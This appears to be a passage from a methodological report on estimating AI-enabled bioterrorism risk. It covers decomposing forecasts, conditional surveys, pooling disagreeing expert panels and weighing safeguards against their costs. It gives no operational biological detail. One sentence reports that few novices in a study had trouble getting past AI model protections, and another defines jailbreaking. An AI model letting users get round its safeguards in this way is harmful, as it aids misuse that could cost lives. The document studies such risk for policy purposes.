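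In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the estimated risk depends heavily on how ability and willingness combine. Righetti's baseline for lone attackers is about 2,000 expected deaths a year. Raising only the share of science and technology graduates who could do the laboratory work, from 1% to 10%, leaves the figure below 10,000. Raising only their willingness to attack, from 0.03 to 1 per million, leaves it below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000, far more than the two separate increases added together. Righetti warns that leaving out such interactions could greatly understate the risk.

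A second connection in Righetti's model is that someone who succeeds at difficult laboratory work is probably unusually capable or persistent, and so more likely than average to overcome the other obstacles too. Several reviewers of a draft raised this point. If four obstacles outside the laboratory were independent and each had a 30% chance of stopping the attacker, the success rate would be about 25%. Righetti adjusts this figure upward by judgment instead of adding a formal correlation.

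The size of that adjustment is unclear, because the report's text gives 50% for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, while its tables use 26% for everyone without a biology doctorate. Using 50% for those people in the model raises the estimated annual risk with AI help from 1.1% to about 2%.

The simplest remedy is to ask experts to judge each step assuming the attacker has passed the earlier ones. Another is to describe two or three levels of AI ability, have experts answer every step for each level, and combine the levels only at the end, as in the correct column of the table. Murray and colleagues used five levels in their cyber survey.

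Analysts can also build the connections into a Bayesian network, a causal graph with probabilities attached. But five parts have ten possible connections, and ten parts have 45. A factor that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs 1,024 probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that standard networks can't represent feedback, such as defenders responding to attacks. They think this is a good argument for using few parts. Estimating a poorly understood correlation can add more uncertainty than it removes.

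### Routes that the list leaves out

Adding up the risk from each listed route underestimates the total if the list is incomplete. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop thought many current methods may effectively produce lower bounds. A lower bound can still help a company compare two safeguards, but it is a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

Righetti's model covers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause. Its central estimate is 0.15% a year, and its 90% range for deaths in such an epidemic starts at 100,000, so nearly all of these epidemics would also count in the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues. The specialists in that survey put the annual risk of any human-caused epidemic of that size at 0.3%, which leaves about 0.15 percentage points for governments, larger groups and laboratory accidents combined. This is only a rough check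 because the two figures come from different people, but a specialist who thinks accidents alone are more likely than 0.15% a year should conclude that at least one of the estimates is wrong.

The list of AI capabilities can also be incomplete, and an omission can greatly understate expected deaths even if it barely changes the estimated probability of an epidemic. Righetti considers a scenario in which AI helps with the discovery of dangerous new viruses as well as with laboratory work and planning. The annual probability of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. Among the specialists who reviewed the model, the median estimate was 7,000 deaths without this capability and 68,000 with it.

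Adding a category for "all other routes" only partly makes up for the routes a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a list of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed some of the main reasons, people should have moved the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics did the same. People seem to give too little probability to whatever a list doesn't mention.

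It is therefore better to ask respondents for their overall estimate before showing them any list, then compare it with the total from the parts. If the overall estimate is higher, the organizer can ask what they had in mind. In the 2022 tournament, this might have revealed which routes to extinction the biorisk experts were considering, since their estimates for particular attacks did not explain their high estimate for extinction.

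### Long chains

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can produce a low figure even when each estimate looks reasonable. If an attacker really has a 90% chance at each of eight steps, the chance of completing them all is 43%. Someone who cautiously estimates 80% for each step gets 17%. People also tend to forget that an attacker who fails at one step can try again or find a way around it. An attacker with a 30% chance per attempt has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

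Multiplying the estimates for each step tends to make the total too low when there are many likely steps and too high when there are a few very unlikely ones. For example, if the true chance at each of two steps is 0.1% and a cautious respondent says 1% for each, the product is 100 times too high.

A chain can be checked against how often whole attempts succeed. Righetti compares the 25% for obstacles outside the laboratory with several historical rates. Terrorists in one database obtained a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in 263 of 581 attempts (45%), but in only 20% of attempts involving biological agents. Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War (6%) injured the target, and 18 of 23 sophisticated robberies succeeded. The 25% is well inside this range and close to the biological rate, so in this case the chain doesn't seem to have pushed the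 estimate down. The comparisons are loose, and the databases probably miss many failed attempts, which would make the true rates lower.

Combining estimates in a chain also widens the uncertainty. For Righetti's reviewers, the typical range spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the annual risk of an epidemic, and 1,000 for expected deaths.

When an estimate is this uncertain, the choice between reporting the median and the mean matters. Righetti's 2,000 deaths a year is the median of the simulations, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year. Someone weighing the cost of a safeguard against the lives it might save needs the mean, because a small chance of a very large number of deaths accounts for much of the expected harm.

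Adding more steps doesn't solve these problems. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when the data are so poor. A detailed model can look more accurate than it is while its answer depends on assumptions nobody can check.

### Two readings of one condition

People can give very different answers to the same part because they read it differently. In the 2025 survey, answers to a question about whether suitable designs for an epidemic already exist fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Righetti found that some people who had answered above 95% were thinking of past pandemic strains, which would not necessarily cause a pandemic today. People also seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures. Righetti gave these answers little weight.

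The survey's answers about willingness had the same problem. For graduates, they ranged from below 0.01 to 100 attempts per million people a year. Righetti estimates that about 100,000 graduates could carry out the work, so the highest answer would mean ten attempts a year by capable graduates alone. A search of past cases found about two comparable graduates in 30 years. Suspecting that some respondents had misread the question, Righetti relied more on the historical cases.

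Even a clearly worded condition can be read in two ways, as Rosenberg and colleagues pointed out. Respondents may consider what they would learn about the world from the event, or what effect the event would have. Bradley and colleagues call these the evidential and causal readings. They add a hypothetical reading, in which respondents answer as if the group's causal graph were correct, even if they disagree with it.

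If an analyst multiplies the probability of a capability by the probability of harm given that capability, the second figure has to be evidential. It has to account for whatever else would probably be true in a world where AI had advanced that far, such as better AI at every other step or stronger safeguards. A causal answer leaves these out. A company deciding whether to release a particular model needs the causal answer, because it wants to know what difference the release would make.

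Organizers can state which reading they want, and they can check for contradictions while the survey is still open. Righetti pointed out clear errors or inconsistencies to reviewers and let them change their answers.

### Does splitting a question improve accuracy?

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reports experiments comparing people's direct estimates of quantities with estimates they built by multiplying simpler ones. Splitting the question improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but otherwise it often made the estimates worse.

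Splitting an estimate into parts helps when the errors in the parts partly cancel. Suppose a person's direct estimate of something unfamiliar is typically wrong by a factor of 50. If they instead estimate four parts, each typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are unrelated, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine. If all four errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 81, which is worse than the direct estimate.

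The annual risk of an engineered epidemic is an extreme and very uncertain quantity, which is a reason to split it into parts. But unlike the quantities in these experiments, it has no known answer. Errors about misuse may also be less likely to cancel, since someone who overestimates AI's abilities would probably overestimate its help at every step. And the experiments tested individuals splitting their own estimates, not panels whose members mean different things by the same part.

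The misuse studies do not test accuracy. Righetti's reviewers gave overall estimates close to those implied by their estimates of the parts, but this shows only that people can reconcile the two.

A fairer test would use questions whose answers will become known. Before the next laboratory trial, an organizer could randomly assign half the forecasters to predict what share of novices will complete all the tasks. The other half would predict the share who complete the first task, then the share of those who complete the second, and so on. The trial's results would show which half came closer, at least for one part of the biological question.

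### A forecast whose condition came true

The 2025 survey includes a conditional forecast about misuse that can be checked, which is rare. The specialists surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the median risk for 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists in early 2026. AI matched them even sooner, but the median in the later survey by Parry and colleagues was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the Active Site results.

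The gap is probably not due to chance. Three quarters of the later respondents put the risk at 1% or less, so the typical earlier specialist's answer of 1.5% would have been in the top quarter. The mix of specialists and superforecasters does not explain the gap either, because the two groups gave similar answers in 2025.

The later respondents might have been less worried people, who would have given well under 0.3% before AI passed the test. Nobody surveyed them before then, so this can't be ruled out. Asking the original respondents the 2025 question again would show whether their estimates had risen.

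Differences between the questions make the gap harder to explain. The later survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate if it had any effect. AI passed the test almost a year before the date in the condition, which left more time for someone to misuse it. Both surveys included accidents and asked about 2028.

Safeguards are a better explanation. The 2025 specialists thought strong protections on AI models and mandatory DNA screening would remove most of the added risk, so later respondents who expected such measures by 2028 could reasonably give a figure near 0.3%. But the protections would have to be stronger than those in Zhang and colleagues' study, where few novices reported trouble getting past them.

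A changed view of the test probably accounts for more of the gap. When experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, they may have imagined an AI much more useful in a laboratory than the models that passed. Anthropic, whose models improved on the same test, argues that quiz performance is not enough to judge AI's contribution to biological risk, and calls for evaluations that involve real people and closely mirror the threat.

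The two panels' answers about laboratory work support this explanation. The later respondents put the risk at 1.3% if half the participants in a repeat of the Active Site trial succeeded at the core tasks, almost the same as the earlier specialists' 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The conditions are not identical, but most of the later respondents thought success at one would be closely linked to success at the other. The panels therefore seem to agree about how dangerous it would be if AI made beginners competent, but they differ about whether a high test score means that it has.

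Conditional questions may also exaggerate people's views, because asking someone to assume a result implies that the result is important. In the 2025 survey, several quite different capabilities each raised the median to around 1.5%, as if respondents were adding a similar amount for any alarming news about AI.

The same effect may appear in the later survey. Its median respondent expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed in the 2025 trial, and still put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When respondents were asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. The comparison is only suggestive, because in the imagined result AI raised the success rate fivefold instead of roughly twofold.

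An analyst who had built a model from the 2025 survey would have raised the chance of the capability to 100% in April 2025 and reported a risk of 1.5%, five times the later panel's figure. Conditional forecasts are still useful for deciding which results to watch for, but the organizer should survey the same people again soon after the condition comes true, before anyone uses the old figure in a calculation.

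The 0.7% that Parry and colleagues collected can be checked in a similar way. If someone repeats the trial and gets a result close to the imagined one, the same people can say whether they still believe that figure.

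## When should the groups' answers be left separate?

Analysts should leave the groups' answers separate when the groups hold different views of the world that nobody can test soon. Pooling is also unnecessary when every group's answer leads to the same decision. If the decision depends on which group is right, someone has to weigh the answers, and it is better for an analyst to do so openly than for each reader to do it privately.

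### The case against one number

Averaging experts' judgments with equal weights means treating the share of experts who hold a view as the probability that the view is right. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments*, objected to this in a debate about climate forecasts. If 16 of 20 scientists trust one kind of climate model, that kind gets 80% of the weight, although the count partly reflects where people happened to train. Instead of averaging, Keith wanted analysts to work out what each expert's view would mean for policy.

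The objection is stronger when few of the people invited take part. About 1,500 specialists were invited to the 2025 biosecurity survey and 46 finished it, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *there is minimal quality data on expert concern on*. The organizers thought the stated workload of 5 to 15 hours might have put many off. The share of those 46 who think the risk is high therefore depends a good deal on who had the time and interest to take part.

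Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who interviewed climate scientists for several studies with Keith, also prefers to show the range of answers. In his 2014 talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he advises organizers to choose experts who cover all the major schools of thought in a field. A panel chosen this way is not a random sample of the field, so its average has no clear meaning.

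Morgan objects most firmly to pooling estimates that feed into a further calculation whose result is not proportional to the input. Suppose again that superforecasters put the annual risk of some attack at 0.1%, biosecurity specialists at 1% and machine learning researchers at 3%. If the risk stays constant for 50 years, these estimates imply a 5%, 39% and 78% chance of at least one attack, which average 41%. An analyst who averages the annual figures to 1.4% and then works out the 50-year risk gets 50%. The second method is wrong because whichever group is right about one year is right about all 50.

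The groups' answers can still be reported as numbers when they are left separate. Morgan describes asking senior members of a board that advises the US Environmental Protection Agency to put numbers on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" differed by a factor of 10,000 between members, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely".

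### What carries over from the argument about extinction

A more sweeping objection concerns whether governments should use such numbers at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay in 2024 about the probability that AI causes human extinction, and reissued it in October 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a skeptic:

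- **Induction** starts from similar past events. Car insurers can do this well, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they use. Extinction from AI has no comparable past events, and the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution tells nobody whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI.
- **Deduction** starts from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact because the system is purely physical, but nobody has such a theory of AI and society.
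- **Subjective judgment** is what remains, and it is what surveys of extinction risk collect.

They also argue on grounds of legitimacy that a government owes people an explanation when it imposes burdens on them, especially if some people bear much more than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models that anyone can download. They doubt that a government can justify this to the people who benefit from such models by citing a speculative probability.

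Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is only about extinction forecasts. They think numerical forecasts are generally good, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. They also accept that extinction forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

Their argument about induction applies to only some parts of misuse risk. Statistics show how many people have the relevant degrees, past epidemics show how many people might die, and laboratory trials can measure how much AI helps beginners. Cyber analysts have even more data. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global damage from cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This estimate is far less precise than those used in car insurance, but a policymaker can check where it came from.

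The number of people who would attempt an attack is much harder to estimate. Morgan warns that knowing a subject well does not always help people predict it, and that it becomes more doubtful whether expertise helps as questions move from natural science toward how individuals and societies behave. The objection to extinction forecasts is therefore strongest for estimates of intent and for any overall estimate that depends heavily on them.

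The argument about legitimacy applies more fully here. A developer barred from releasing a model could reasonably ask why, and an average of three groups' opinions would be a poor answer. A trial in which the model made beginners much more successful would be a better answer, though a government would still have to judge how many beginners want to cause harm.

### Someone has to weigh the answers

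One objection to leaving the answers separate is that a company or government still has to decide what to do, and waiting is itself a decision. Health economists face the same difficulty when they use expert opinion about how long patients will live. According to *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, it is sometimes reasonable to give a decision maker each expert's distribution separately. But the distribution often has to go into a larger model with other uncertain inputs, and running every combination can become a burden. With three groups' figures for each of five inputs, there are 243 combinations.

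Publishing a table of separate answers also leaves the weighting to the reader. Suppose an official is willing to tolerate an annual risk of 0.5% and, after reading the three estimates, decides that no safeguards are needed. If the official is in effect taking a weighted mean, and gives the specialists and the machine learning researchers equal weight, the superforecasters must have at least 79% of the weight. The official may never have thought about this weighting, and nobody else can challenge it if it isn't stated.

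This reply is convincing when the groups' answers point to different decisions, but it doesn't refute Morgan. An analyst can publish the separate answers and show which weights would lead to which decision. The reader then has to defend a particular weighting, such as 79% for the superforecasters.

### When pooling cannot change the decision

Whether the weights matter depends on how much risk the decision maker will tolerate. The next table compares the same three estimates with three tolerances. The last two columns use geometric means. The first mean weights each group equally, and the second weights each person equally on a panel of 89 superforecasters, 46 specialists and 10 machine learning researchers.

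| Tolerated annual risk | Groups whose estimate is higher | Groups count equally (0.67%) | People count equally (0.26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | All three | Too risky | Too risky |
| 0.5% | Specialists and machine learning researchers | Too risky | Acceptable |
| 5% | None | Acceptable | Acceptable |

If the tolerance is 0.05% or 5%, the weights don't affect the decision, because any weighted average lies between the lowest and highest estimates, which are both on the same side of the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.5%, the decision depends on whether the analyst gives equal weight to each group or to each person.

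The rule that pooling is irrelevant when all the groups are on the same side of the tolerance has two exceptions. The first is that the groups may have separate evidence that adds up. The two people in the earlier example, at 2.9% and 4.8%, were both below a tolerance of 5%, but sharing what they knew should have taken them to 13%. The groups therefore need to exchange evidence before anyone concludes that they agree.

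Reporting only a group's median can also conceal a much higher mean. If ten machine learning researchers answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, their median is 3% and their mean is 7.7%. The median is then within a 5% tolerance, but the mean exceeds it.

### Ranges and rival models

The simplest way to keep the answers separate is to publish each group's median with its spread. Parry and colleagues did something similar for the whole panel and for the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial. After seeing the trial's result, those 15 lowered their median probability of a large outbreak in 2028 to 0.10%, half the whole panel's figure. Readers who think accuracy on the trial matters can use the lower figure.

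Even a published spread may be too narrow, because experts tend to be overconfident. Morgan gives the example of the speed of light. For more than two decades, physicists' official margins of error did not include today's best value.

Some respondents can give a bound on a probability more easily than an estimate of it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* says that organizers can adapt most elicitation methods to collect such bounds. A misuse survey could ask whether the annual risk is above or below 0.5%, if the decision depends on that figure. Data can also supply a bound. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime center in 2024, and Anterola and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the harm from cybercrime.

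Another approach is to ask each expert to weigh the rival explanations instead of only defending their own. Morgan describes a study of the cancer risk from formaldehyde in which experts judged how likely each of several biological models was to be correct. For misuse, one model might be that almost nobody would attempt an attack whatever AI made possible, and another that willingness to attack grows with ability. If an expert thinks the risk is 0.1% under the first model and 3% under the second, and gives the models a 70% and 30% chance of being correct, the overall estimate is 0.97%. Publishing all four figures lets readers change the weights when they learn something about attackers' intent.

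Decision makers can also run the whole analysis separately for each set of judgments. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, recommends this when experts differ, and adds that large differences can be an advantage because they may reveal different schools of thought. If the analyses agree on a ranking or a proportional change, disagreement about the level of risk may not matter.

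The estimates for lone attackers in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* allow such a check. Righetti compared the model's results with the closest matching answers in the 2025 survey. The table adds the median estimates of the model's reviewers.

| Source | Annual risk without new AI help | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's model | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 times |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 times |
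| The six specialists among them | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 times |
| 2025 survey | 0.3% | About 2% | About 7 times |

All four estimates of the increase are between threefold and sevenfold. They are not independent, since the reviewers had read a draft and Righetti used some of the survey's other answers in the model. But Righetti chose the model's baseline without knowing the survey's 0.3% figure.

In Parry and colleagues' survey, superforecasters, biosecurity specialists and virologists also all gave higher outbreak risks when they imagined more novices succeeding in a repeat of the trial. A developer could therefore promise stronger safeguards if a repeat finds that a stated share of novices succeed with AI, without first settling how high the risk is.

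### Would safeguards be worth having at every estimate?

The 2025 survey's results on safeguards are the best candidate for a conclusion that holds even when the groups disagree about the level of risk. The specialists whom Williams and colleagues surveyed thought two measures would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a fall of 68%, if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Respondents also expected the two measures to return the risk nearly to its baseline if AI had helped only 10% of non-experts.

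These figures are the specialists' medians. Williams and colleagues report in words that the superforecasters also expected the measures to substantially reduce the risk and remove most of the increase from AI. In the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive described superforecasters and specialists as "relatively aligned" on AI risks in biology and cybersecurity and on safeguards against them. Some of the institute's cybersecurity work was still private, so outsiders could not yet check that part of the claim.

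Suppose all three groups in the invented case think safeguards would remove 68% of the risk. The next table uses an assumed death toll of 100,000 for an epidemic and a value of about $8.3 million for each death avoided, the figure implied by Righetti's conversion of 12,000 deaths into roughly $100 billion.

| Group | Risk without safeguards | Risk with them | Deaths avoided a year | Value a year |
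|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.03% | 68 | $0.6 billion |
| Biosecurity specialists | 1% | 0.32% | 680 | $5.7 billion |
| Machine learning researchers | 3% | 0.96% | 2,040 | $17 billion |

If the safeguards cost $300 million a year, all three groups should support them, so nobody needs a pooled estimate. If they cost $2 billion, the superforecasters should oppose them and the others should support them. The groups can also agree about the proportion and still disagree about whether the safeguards are enough. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the specialists would now accept the remaining risk, but the machine learning researchers would not.

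One way to decide without weighting the groups is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. At a cost of $2 billion, adopting the safeguards wastes $1.4 billion a year if the superforecasters are right. Rejecting them loses $15 billion if the machine learning researchers are right, so the rule favors adopting them.

But this rule depends heavily on who is on the panel. If the safeguards cost $5 billion, the rule still favors adopting them when all three groups are included. Without the machine learning researchers, it favors rejecting them, because the worst mistake from rejecting them would cost $0.7 billion, compared with $4.4 billion from adopting them. An organizer could therefore change the decision by inviting or leaving out one group, even though the rule appears to avoid weighting the groups.

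The burden of the two measures in the survey may be harder to agree on, because both were demanding. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one combined protections against jailbreaking, meaning tricks that get an AI to ignore its restrictions, with a requirement that the most advanced models stay proprietary. Companies could then no longer release those models' weights for anyone to download and run. The other required sellers of synthetic DNA in major economies to screen their customers and orders.

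Narayanan and Kapoor think an uncertain probability cannot justify a policy like a ban on releasing weights. Screening DNA orders burdens fewer people. The 0.4% estimate is for the risk with both measures in place, so it is not evidence that screening alone would bring the risk that low. A government that wanted to start with screening, the less contested measure, would need respondents' estimates for screening alone.

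### What developers and regulators do with the numbers

Companies and regulators rarely say how they would use divergent estimates. Righetti makes the most explicit comparison between an estimate and a company's policy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Righetti concludes that AI help with laboratory work and planning meets this definition, at 14,000 expected deaths a year, as does the same help plus virus discovery, at 52,000.

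OpenAI's definition gives the size of a harm but not its probability, whereas Righetti's figures are averages over many years, in most of which nothing happens. Any epidemic in the model would kill thousands of people, so it would count as severe however unlikely it was. If the definition is read as a limit on expected deaths, the 2,000 deaths a year expected without new AI help already meet it. It makes most sense to compare the definition with the harm that AI adds.

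On that reading, the groups' medians lead to the same answer. In the first scenario, Righetti's model estimates 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, compared with about 6,000 using the medians for all the reviewers and about 2,000 using the specialists' medians. All three are in the thousands, though the specialists' figure is only just high enough. The financial part of the definition is less clear, because the first scenario comes to about $100 billion a year, short of "hundreds of billions", and the second to about $440 billion.

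The same definition can also imply very different limits on the acceptable probability, depending on how many people an epidemic would kill. If a company would accept at most 2,000 expected deaths a year and an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, as in Righetti's model, the limit would be 0.08% a year. All three groups' estimates in the invented case are above that. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the limit would be 2%, and only the machine learning researchers' estimate is above it. A disagreement about the death toll could therefore matter more than the choice of pooling rule.

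Righetti also plots the scenarios by likelihood and impact, as the UK's National Risk Register does. On this chart, AI help moves lone attacks into a more concerning category. Righetti recommends targeted safeguards, comparing them to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars.

According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The main biosecurity surveys ask about 100,000 deaths, so the answers are weak evidence about the risks these laws cover. The groups might also disagree in a different direction about smaller harms. In the 2022 tournament, biorisk experts expected more biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people than superforecasters did, but fewer of the largest attacks.

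These laws also complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between public policy and private decisions. A company may choose its own method of estimating risk, but once a law relies on the result, the estimate affects people who had no say in it.

No AI developer or regulator appears to have published a rule for combining the answers of panels that disagree. Anterola and colleagues describe companies' thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk estimation and modeling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define the term and that specialists do not agree on its meaning. They also find that researchers studying catastrophic AI risk usually handle disagreement implicitly, by discussing it or describing several scenarios.
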